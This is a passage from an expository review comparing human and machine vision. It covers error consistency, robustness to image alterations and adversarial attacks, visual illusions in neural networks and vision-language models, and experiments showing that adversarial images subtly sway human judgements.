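Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore use a measure called error consistency, which captures whether two systems fail on the same images more often than their accuracies predict. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two systems. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction of the images equal to

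c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Let c_obs be the fraction on which this actually happens. Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that the two systems fail on exactly the same images. Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 images and each get 20 wrong. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many errors they share:

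| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

On cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. In the example above, these values would correspond to about nine and five shared errors, compared with four expected by chance. The average κ with people was 0.080 for AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, and 0.066 for a network designed to imitate the primate visual system.

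Networks agreed with one another far more than people did. On line drawings, two networks of different designs reached a κ of 0.793. Part of the difference may come from lapses and internal noise in human answers, which cause errors that don't recur from one person to the next. Shared training data also seems to matter. In the 2021 experiments, ResNet-50 and a network of another design, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68 on line drawings, while two ResNet-50 networks trained on different picture sets had a κ of 0.10. On silhouettes, however, the two pairs had κ values of 0.71 and 0.67, so training data can't be the whole explanation.

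The 2021 results also show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had an average κ of 0.169 with people, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.208. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, had the highest value, 0.281. The more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people still led, but not on the other twelve.

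Low error consistency is an advantage for safety because a person can correct a network only on images the person gets right. In the worked example, a person who shares 4 errors with the network can correct 16 of its 20 mistakes, but one who shares 12 can correct only 8. By the same arithmetic, people could correct a smaller share of machines' mistakes if those mistakes were human-like, as Anthony Zador wants them to be.

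### Geometric masks and a human scale of difficulty

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of image alteration, including semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers counted how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which happened 10.3% of the time for the best model, DINOv2-G. The fitted trend in this rate falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to about 23% for the largest, a modest improvement for an 18,000-fold increase in data. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the improvement is not due to data alone.

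Six people also took a version of the geometric-mask test. With no time limit, they sorted 25 pictures into ten categories at each of four difficulty levels, which ranged from no pattern to a roughly half-opaque one. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. Most of the five models often did much worse, even with the faintest pattern. The exception was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained on similar patterns. Networks trained this way could handle new arrangements of shapes but not new colours, much as the 2018 networks had failed to transfer from one kind of noise to another.

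This is good evidence that people don't share a particular weakness of these models. It's weaker evidence that people have fewer weaknesses overall, because Zimmerli and colleagues chose the pattern for how well it worked against some of the models, and nobody searched for the pattern that would work best against people.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ask what "out of distribution" could mean for people, who learn from a lifetime of varied experience instead of a fixed training set. They propose measuring it by how hard people find the images. They reanalysed the Tübingen data, which gave them 65 conditions, each a particular strength of a particular alteration, with four participants per condition. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and then calculated

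Δ = (mean logit on altered images − mean logit on unaltered images) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on unaltered images. A score of −3 means that average performance was three of these standard deviations below normal. The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people were only guessing, so the researchers left it out of their comparison with models.

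In the reference group, models were usually more accurate than people. On the harder images, the set of images one person got wrong matched another person's more closely than almost any model's. Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, made the most human-like errors in both the near and far groups. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small local filters, made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the near group but less human-like errors in the far group. A model that makes human-like errors on slightly degraded images may therefore stop doing so on heavily degraded ones. CLIP and BLIP, the image-and-text models tested, date from 2021 and 2022, so these results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

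The scale is useful for comparing blur with noise at matched difficulty, but it measures how difficult an alteration is for people, not how unfamiliar it is. Heavy blur would count as far out of distribution even for a short-sighted person who sees it every morning, and an alteration nobody had seen before would count as normal if people coped with it. Because anything people handle well counts as in distribution, they can't be robust out of distribution by this definition. The scale therefore can't be used to test the premise that people are robust where AI is not.

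### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The best-studied test of robustness to optimised changes uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square, and limits the change in any pixel value to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3% (an L∞ limit). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that was 93.68% accurate on unaltered images and 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

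RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such results, ranks this network first. A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under the strongest attack known against it. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, based on how it rose with model size and data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

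The researchers then asked whether people would do better than 90%. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. The three people got about 64% right on average, or roughly 1,675 images. The researchers assumed that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, which brings the total to 9,046 out of 10,000, or about 90%.

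This figure is best read as an upper limit on the three people's accuracy, because people make mistakes on tiny photographs too. If they misread even 5% of the images they never saw, the estimate would fall below 87%. The comparison with the network's 74% is also uneven, since the network faced a white-box attack and people faced only a transferred one. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures don't show how people would perform under an attack designed to fool them.

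The three people also classified the original versions of the same images, and did about 25% worse on average on the attacked ones. Some attacked images were hard to make out, and others looked like a different object. Bartoldson and colleagues call an image "invalid" if its labelled class is no longer recognisable. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants (the three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

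Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This is reasonable for grading networks, since a network should not be penalized for failing to recognize a horse that is no longer visible. But it is circular as a measure of human robustness because it removes most of the images that people got wrong, just as a definition of adversarial examples is circular if it excludes whatever fools people. The attack misled people even though it was not designed to, and other researchers have designed attacks specifically for people.

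### Giant objects that people miss

People can also miss things that networks find. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017), 60 people had one second to look for a named object, such as a toothbrush, in a computer-generated scene. In some scenes the object was three to four times its normal size. People missed these giant objects more often than normal ones. Even when their gaze landed on the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones.

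The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations for why people missed the giant objects. When they enlarged the whole scene along with the object, people found it nearly every time, so its size on the screen was not the problem. To check whether the giant objects were just hard to recognize, they showed them alone on a grey background to another group and kept only the ones that more than 80% of viewers could name. People still missed 29% of the giant objects, compared with 16% of the normal ones.

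Three object-detection networks showed no such drop, but they did not use size when it would have helped. One gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard was a mobile phone. The keyboard lay near a hand, where a phone might be, but was about five times larger than the hand. People rarely made such mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that the brain uses the scene to predict how big an object should be and quickly discounts anything of the wrong size. This strategy saves time and prevents false alarms, and it fails only in scenes that almost never occur. People also adapted to those scenes, missing fewer giant objects by the last of five blocks of trials.

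This is a problem for selective emulation. If Eckstein and colleagues are right, the same mechanism makes people ignore the keyboard and miss the toothbrush, so an engineer who copied it would get both effects. But the experiment doesn't prove that a single mechanism causes both.

A network can outperform people on altered images without having better vision. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used optimisation to make large, visible changes that turned the object into coloured noise but preserved a network's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the network under test stayed at 100% accuracy, while a second network that stood in for human viewers fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people also found a gap. The network did so well because the optimisation was designed to preserve its answer, though its accuracy alone would make it look superhumanly robust.

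### What makes a comparison fair

Viewing time affects how people compare with models. The lead that models had gained by 2021 was over people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with longer. The short display suits research on whether a network resembles the brain's first rapid response to a picture. It is less suitable for testing how well people cope in daily life, where they can usually look again or move closer, although someone driving fast may get only a glimpse.

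The choice of answers can also favor either people or machines. Most people can't name a hundred breeds of dog, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped the networks' 1,000 categories into 16 everyday ones. The ten categories in the geometric-mask test were easier still, because they were visually distinct. Someone who can make out only a steeple behind the pattern can safely answer "church". The models chose from the same ten categories. Still, a score above 93% in such a test doesn't mean that people could name whatever lay behind the pattern.

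It is hard to tell whether an altered image is new to the people or models being tested. People know sketches, silhouettes and line drawings from picture books, which may help explain why they still outperformed the models on them. The training data for models that learn from hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many unusual pictures too. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably included grey and low-contrast images, but few examples of the stranger alterations. Developers may also alter training images themselves. One family of networks, SimCLR, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast pictures because its training images had been randomly recoloured and blurred. Ordinary networks did just as well after training on images altered in the same way.

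Finally, the result can depend on whether the images were chosen at the point where people fail or the point where machines fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. At the last step, human accuracy fell by 71 percentage points, but machine accuracy on the same pictures fell by only 14 points. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. But when other researchers used a machine's failures to decide where to stop, machine accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and human accuracy by a small one.

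## Visual illusions in people and in models

A drawing becomes known as an illusion only if most people misperceive it, so illusions are an extreme case of selecting images that people get wrong. We can't use them to estimate how often human vision fails, but they can help us work out whether its flaws and strengths come from the same mechanisms. Adversarial images that mislead people might count as a new class of illusion, although the classic illusions are simple patterns that nobody had to optimise.

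### Three illusions

In the orientation-tilt illusion, a viewer judges the angle of the stripes in a small disc surrounded by a larger striped area. *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that the inner stripes seem to tilt slightly away from the outer ones when the two differ by about 30 degrees, and slightly towards them when they differ by about 60 degrees. Because the error changes direction, a model can't reproduce the illusion just by averaging the two angles.

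When two striped patterns, called gratings, drift side by side at the same speed, the one with lower contrast looks slower. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the light and dark stripes. On average, a grating with 70% contrast has to move about 35% more slowly to look as fast as one with 10% contrast moving at 2 degrees of visual angle per second.

In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) studied how the effect of contrast on perceived speed varies. Six people spent about an hour a day for five days comparing gratings with contrasts of 3%, 15% and 95%, at speeds from 1 to 12 degrees per second. The fainter grating looked slower to everyone in almost every condition, but the size of the effect differed from person to person. One participant showed no significant bias when comparing the 3% and 15% gratings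 at the highest speed. As speed rose, the illusion tended to weaken for the 3% and 15% pair and strengthen for the 15% and 95% pair. Practice had no consistent effect on the illusion.

The Kanizsa square consists of four discs, each missing a quarter. When the gaps face inwards, most people see a square with sharp edges. If the discs are dark, the square looks brighter than the background, although both are the same shade.

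Knowing about an illusion usually doesn't remove it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, points out that they still look unequal after someone has measured them. People can act correctly by trusting the ruler over their eyes, but they look for a second source of information only if they suspect that the first is wrong.

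### Illusions as good guesses

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argue that a well-designed visual system would produce many motion illusions when its measurements are unreliable. Their model assumes that motion measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. It uses Bayes' rule to combine each measurement with a prior, which gives the probability of each speed before the measurement.

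The simplest case is motion along a line, with negative numbers for motion to the left. Suppose that true speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Each measurement m is the true speed plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The best estimate of the speed is then

v̂ = m · s²/(s² + σ²).

If s² and σ² are both 4, the best estimate is half the measurement. Halving the measurement reduces the variance of the noise from 4 to 1, but makes the estimate too low by an average of v/2, where v is the true speed. The average squared error is therefore 1 + v²/4. Using the measurement itself as the estimate would give an average squared error of 4 at every speed.

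| True speed | Squared error, measurement alone | Squared error, best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 26 |
| Average over the prior | 4 | 2 |

Halving the measurement cuts the average error from 4 to 2. It lowers the error at any true speed below about 3.5 in either direction, which covers about 92% of cases, but at a true speed of 10 it raises the error from 4 to 26. Such speeds almost never occur under this prior, but they might be common in another environment, where the same rule would do more harm than good.

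The effect of contrast follows from the same formula. Fainter stripes give a noisier measurement, so the prior has more influence. If σ² rises from 4 to 12, the best estimate falls from half the measurement to a quarter of it, and the same motion looks half as fast on average.

The model also explains an illusion of direction. A thin, faint rhombus that moves horizontally seems to move diagonally, but a fatter or higher-contrast one seems to move horizontally. A view of part of a straight edge reveals only the motion at right angles to the edge, so many combinations of speed and direction fit it. The slowest of these is motion at right angles. The sides of a thin rhombus run in similar directions, so one slow diagonal motion roughly fits them all. If the edges are clear, or run in very different directions, a rough fit is not good enough. Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses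 ranging from thin to fat, and the model closely matched the directions the participants reported.

One assumption accounts for an impressive number of illusions, but the evidence for it is indirect. Weiss and colleagues had no direct measurements showing that slow motion is more common, and they set the model's one free parameter by hand for each experiment. They also made a testable prediction that, if the parameter is a stable trait, people who are especially prone to one of these illusions should also be prone to the others. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues fitted a similar model to their six participants, it accounted for 78% of the variation in the results and implied that some people expect slow motion much more strongly than others. The model could not explain why higher speeds weakened the illusion at low contrasts but strengthened it at high ones.

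Other findings challenge the slow-speed prior more directly. *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, by Thompson, Brooks and Hammett, reports that faint patterns can look faster than clear ones at higher speeds. A slow-speed prior predicts the opposite, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues did not find a significant reversal in a similar experiment. *But Still It Moves* (2020) favours the explanation that people have learned how contrast and speed go together in natural images. Its experiment made motion harder to judge without changing the contrast, which should make the motion look slower if people rely on a slow-speed prior, but not if they rely on a learned link with contrast. Even if the learned link is the right explanation, the illusion is still a side effect of using regularities that are normally helpful.

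Laboratory illusions don't always carry over to daily life. Objects appear to move more slowly at low contrast, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012) confirms that people underestimate speed when contrast falls equally across a whole scene. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and the paper reports that this makes people overestimate speed.

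The slow-speed prior has a drawback, but according to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (2013), a model that includes it performs better on average with naturalistic images than one that doesn't. Psychologists have offered similar rational explanations for some biases in judgement.

An engineer could try to keep the benefit without the illusion by copying the rule and changing the prior. Raising s² from 4 to 100 reduces the average squared error at a true speed of 10 from 26 to about 3.8. But if most speeds are still slow, this also removes most of the benefit, because the average squared error over all speeds rises from 2 to about 3.7, which is hardly better than using the measurement alone.

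A more flexible system could switch priors when the environment changed. Under the original prior, fewer than one in 2,000 measurements would be 10 or more in either direction, so a few of them would be strong evidence that the prior was wrong. People may not switch so readily. Sotiropoulos and colleagues showed participants fast gratings four times as often as slow ones, partly to test whether they would come to expect faster motion, and found no consistent change over five days.

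### Correcting the tilt illusion in γ-Net

Linsley and colleagues built a network that showed a human illusion, trained the illusion away and measured what else changed. Their study is the most direct evidence on whether a strength of the visual system can be separated from a failure. The network, γ-Net, finds the outlines of objects in photographs. Its design is based on a model of the first visual area of the cortex, in which groups of neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of an image suppress or boost one another's activity. In the illusion, outer stripes change the perceived angle of the stripes inside them. In the model, when the inner and outer stripes have similar angles, suppression is stronger and pushes the perceived angle of the inner stripes away from the outer ones. When the angles are very different, boosting is stronger and pulls the perceived angle towards the outer stripes.

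γ-Net learns the strengths of these connections from data. It is recurrent, meaning that it processes the same picture repeatedly, in eight steps, with feedback between its layers. On a photograph of zebras, for example, it gradually suppresses the stripes and keeps the outlines of the bodies.

The researchers tested γ-Net on BSDS500, a collection of 500 photographs in which people have marked the contours of objects. The score rises when a network finds more of the marked contours and falls when it reports false ones. With the full training set, including altered copies of the photographs, γ-Net scored 0.802. People scored 0.803, and BDCN, a leading network that processes each picture in a single pass, scored 0.806.

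γ-Net's advantage was that it needed fewer examples. When the researchers left out the altered copies, γ-Net performed as well with a tenth of the training photographs as BDCN did with all of them. Both networks had already learned to recognise objects from a much larger collection, so only the contour training was brief. γ-Net also learned from fewer examples than a leading rival when the task was to find cell membranes in microscope images.

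To test for the tilt illusion, Linsley and colleagues froze γ-Net and trained a small additional network, called a decoder, to read the angle of a grating from γ-Net's output. Each training grating had stripes at only one angle. When they surrounded a grating with stripes at another angle, the decoder made the same pattern of errors as people do. Its estimates shifted away from the surrounding angle when the two angles were similar and towards it when they were dissimilar. Nobody had trained γ-Net to produce this illusion, and BDCN did not show it.

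They then trained γ-Net to give the true angle of the inner stripes. This time they froze the decoder, so the improvement had to come from changes within γ-Net. As a control, they gave another copy of γ-Net the same kind of extra training on plain gratings, which produce no illusion. This separated the effect of correcting the illusion from the effect of any further training.

Correcting the illusion made γ-Net significantly worse at finding object contours. Across 200 test photographs, the average difference in performance between the corrected network and the control was nearly as large as the standard deviation of that difference (t = 13.57). The corrected network responded more to small edges and less to the outlines of objects. The connections that produced the illusion had apparently been helping to filter out irrelevant detail.

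This is good evidence that the strength and the failure were linked in this network, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable, because the researchers tried only one way of correcting the illusion. An engineer might leave γ-Net alone and add a separate stage that corrects the angle afterwards. A version of γ-Net with only the sideways connections within each layer also showed the full illusion but was worse at finding contours, so a model can reproduce the human error without the full human strength.

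With enough training data, BDCN matched γ-Net's accuracy without having the illusion. In this task, then, the illusion was associated with learning from few examples. The experiment measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether correcting the illusion would make γ-Net less robust to unfamiliar or attacked images.

### Networks with and without illusory contours

Feedback also seems to matter for the Kanizsa square. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) built networks based on predictive coding. In this theory, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below and uses the prediction errors to update its own activity. The researchers trained the networks first to reconstruct small natural photographs, then to tell real squares from sets of four Pac-Man shapes facing in random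 directions. During training, the networks never saw the shapes all facing inwards, which produces the illusion in people, or all facing outwards, which does not.

On the first pass, the networks gave both arrangements almost no chance of being a square. After 100 rounds of feedback, they gave the inward-facing shapes a probability of 0.478 on average and the outward-facing ones 0.201. Ordinary networks without feedback gave both a probability of 0.003 or less. The rise for the outward-facing shapes suggests that feedback made the networks more likely to report squares in general, but its effect was much larger for the inward-facing shapes, which create the illusion.

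A network could make this distinction by checking the corners without forming anything like an illusory square, so Pang and colleagues examined the networks' reconstructed pictures. For inward-facing shapes, the illusory square differed in brightness from its surroundings by about 2% of the full range, although the original picture had no such difference. This was five to ten times the difference for the other arrangements, but far below the 30% to 60% for a real square. The illusion disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback. It also depended on training on the natural photographs. Networks trained only on squares and Pac-Man shapes responded the same way to the inward-facing and outward-facing arrangements.

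These results fit the idea that the illusion comes from filling in contours that are usually there, since in natural scenes an edge that disappears behind something often continues on the other side. Pang and colleagues also cite evidence that predictive coding can make networks more robust to noise and attacks, but they did not test whether removing the illusion would reduce that robustness.

Many successful networks show few human illusions. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested 15 image networks on the Müller-Lyer illusion and two illusions of size in *MindSet*. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger when surrounded by small circles than by large ones. In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical arcs looks longer. The researchers trained decoders to read sizes from each network's internal activity and reported the layer with the largest effect. Even in that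 layer, they consistently found no Müller-Lyer illusion. Results for the Ebbinghaus illusion were mixed. Most networks showed the Jastrow illusion, but some of the estimated sizes were about ten times the true size, which no person would report.

Most of these networks score highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark that measures how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour. A high score therefore doesn't mean a network sees as people do. Engineers can copy some features of biological vision without copying every illusion, but they may have missed the mechanisms that make human vision useful.

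### Perceiving an illusion and recalling one

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, are trained on data that includes famous illusions and explanations of them. If such a model answers that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer, it may be processing the picture as a person would, or it may have recognised the drawing and reproduced what people write about it.

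Tomer Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested vision-language models with pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none. For example, he drew lines of obviously different lengths in the style of the Müller-Lyer illusion, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these pictures as illusions. When told in the prompt that the picture was an illusion, they did so for all or nearly all of them. They even reported illusions in some of the simple shapes that Ullman had included to check that they could answer basic questions.

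The test had only ten illusions, and Ullman did not test people because the correct answers seemed obvious. But later models failed in a similar way. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on equal numbers of original illusions and altered versions that reversed the correct answer. Always giving the textbook answer would score 50%. The models strongly favoured that answer and performed at chance. They made similar errors on images other than illusions, often counting three stripes on an Adidas-like logo that had four.

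In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions. A model got credit only if it answered correctly both when asked whether two parts were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions but 4.45% on altered versions in which the correct answer was reversed. When the researchers removed the elements that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus figure, GPT-5 scored 96.55% on the originals and 52.24% on the altered versions. Poor visual perception therefore explains some of GPT-5's errors, but the familiar illusion made its performance much worse.

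Not every model behaved this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.52% on the original illusions and 50.66% on the altered ones, which gives no sign that it was repeating a memorised answer. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. It may have begun to perceive the illusion, or it may just have answered "different" more often. To tell which happened, an experimenter needs to know which circle or line the model identifies as larger.

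Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, including versions that reversed the direction of the illusion and control versions without the elements that cause it. He then collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without a thinking step. When he asked what was physically true, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases, and Sonnet did so in less than 1%. When he asked how the picture looked, illusory answers were common, and they still made up 71% to 89% of answers when the prompt gave the true answer first.

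This looks like the human pattern, in which knowing the truth does not change the appearance. Sonnet's answers also depended partly on the picture. When it used its thinking step and named one side as larger or lighter, it chose the side predicted by the illusion 85% of the time, even after the prompt had said that the two sides were equal. A simple preference for one side would give 50%, because the pictures were also shown reversed. So Sonnet must have used the details of these new drawings. Watanabe found effects that depended on the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions.

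Other answers seemed to come from recognising the figure. Sonnet and Haiku reported movement in control versions of two motion illusions, which should look still to people. They also reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of answers about a Kanizsa figure with its gaps facing outwards, and Sonnet reported one more often for this figure than for the real illusion. By contrast, Pang and colleagues' much smaller networks responded more strongly to the illusory figure than to the control.

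Even the answers that depend on the picture have two possible explanations. Sonnet may represent one line as longer, or it may measure both lines correctly, detect the fins and infer what a person would say. Either process would produce correct answers about physical length and humanlike answers about appearance. Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish them. Researchers could look inside the models for a distorted estimate of length, as Pang and colleagues looked for a brighter square in their networks' reconstructions.

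A model can seem human on a standard illusion by recalling what people say about it. If someone then makes one of the illusion's lines twice as long as the other, the model may still call them equal. Anthony Zador wants to avoid this kind of alien error, and it matters to anyone who hopes that human-like machines will make only familiar mistakes.

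## Adversarial images shown to people

Experiments since 2018 have found that people are sensitive to adversarial examples, although the NeuroAI roadmap says they are not. The size of the effect depends heavily on which networks are used to build the attack, how large the change to the image is and what counts as a mistake.

### A glimpse of an attacked photograph

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) needed an attack that might work on a brain whose internals they could not inspect. They built it against ten image networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also placed a simulated retina in front of the networks, which kept the centre of the picture sharp and blurred it more towards the edges. This stopped the attack from relying on details that a viewer's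 eye would lose. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale (an L∞ budget of 32), which is large enough for people to notice.

Thirty-eight people sorted photographs into two categories. Each session used one of three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The participant then pressed one of two buttons. The short display caused mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which made small effects easier to detect. The short display and the masks also limited feedback in the brain, as in the Tübingen experiments.

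The researchers compared four kinds of picture:

- the original photograph;
- the attacked photograph, altered so that networks would mistake a cat for a dog, for example;
- the original photograph with the attack's pattern added upside down;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered to resemble one of the two possible answers.

The upside-down pattern controlled for image quality. Any noise makes a photograph harder to recognize, and the flipped pattern contained the same noise but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to build the attack, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

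People were less accurate on attacked photographs than on the flipped controls. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Not everyone was affected; accuracy was lower on the attacked photographs in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one participant sorting one pair of categories.

The aeroplane condition gives better evidence that the attack did more than degrade the image. Neither available answer was correct, so degradation alone would have left people choosing each answer about half the time. But in all three pairs of categories, they chose the answer the attack favoured more than half the time. This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

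### Whether more time protects people

Elsayed and colleagues report that the attacked photographs generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Their evidence was informal. They invited readers to look at the examples and asked 13 people by email about a spider that many participants had taken for a snake.

They offer two explanations. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust once they have time to use it, in which case engineers should study that feedback and copy it. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different attacks, because an attack built on networks without feedback does not transfer to a brain that is using it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all ten networks lacked feedback.

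*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is by a larger team that included all seven of the 2018 researchers. Its first experiment reanalyzes the 2018 experiment, with the same 38 participants, according to the paper's data statement, so it is not a replication. In the newer analysis, errors rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control.

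The team also repeated the cat and dog task with 50 new participants and no time limit. People made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked photographs and 8.9% of the controls. The 4.6-point gap is within the range found with brief viewing, so extra time did not clearly make the attack less effective. But Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the pattern may have hidden useful parts of the animal instead of making it look like the other animal.

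### Small changes and unlimited viewing

The new experiments used much smaller changes, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. At these sizes people make few errors when naming the object, so Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category. Google DeepMind (2024) published an example in which one copy of an omelette photograph is altered so that a network classifies it as a truck, and the other so that a network classifies it as a cat. The question is which is more cat-like. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

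Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions. In one, two copies of a cat photograph were altered so that one looked more like a cat to the networks and the other looked less like one. This version could not rule out that the attack had merely sharpened one copy and blurred the other. In another, one copy had the attack's pattern and the other had its mirror image, so both had the same amount of noise. The third version, which included the omelette example, used the same pair of pictures for two different questions. A participant who always chose the clearer copy would score 50% across the two questions, so a higher score means that the answers depended on the category in the question.

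People favoured the same copy as the networks in all three versions. Averaged over the four budgets, the shift was about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first version and 5 to 7 in the other two. It grew with the budget but was still detectable at a budget of 2, where people in the omelette version chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network not used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time.

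To compare these figures, suppose that the attack determines the answer on a fraction q of trials and that the rest are guesses. The predicted copy is then chosen on a fraction 0.5 + q/2 of trials, which gives a q of 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

The results also bear on which features of the brain matter. Attacks built on convolutional networks and on vision transformers both influenced people, although transformers compare distant parts of an image in a way that has no obvious counterpart in the visual system. In direct comparisons, people preferred the transformer-based attacks. The patterns in these attacks followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose pattern had stronger edges. Adding the simulated retina made no reliable difference, although in 2018 the researchers had suspected it was important. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that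 people and networks respond to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images, whatever their internal structure.

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the team, warns of AI that could generate video, sound and text to manipulate one particular person, and takes the experiment as a sign that people may be open to such control. The experiment offers only limited support for this. A shift of two percentage points would change 20,000 out of a million choices, but only if people were otherwise undecided, as they were about the omelettes. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attack could change something like how trustworthy a politician looks.

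### Guessing what the machine saw

Deciding which omelette looks more like a cat is a judgement of resemblance, since nobody thinks either picture shows a cat. Zhou and Firestone (2019) studied this kind of judgement in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, and the other three used altered digits, photographs or 3D objects. The researchers told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess its answer. Depending on the experiment, 81% to 98% of participants matched the machine more often than chance.

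Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people, not answers. When there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on just 2 of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people gave the machine's answer:

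| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Pattern: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of 8 static-like patterns | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
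| Altered handwritten digit: 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with an altered patch: 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D object: 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

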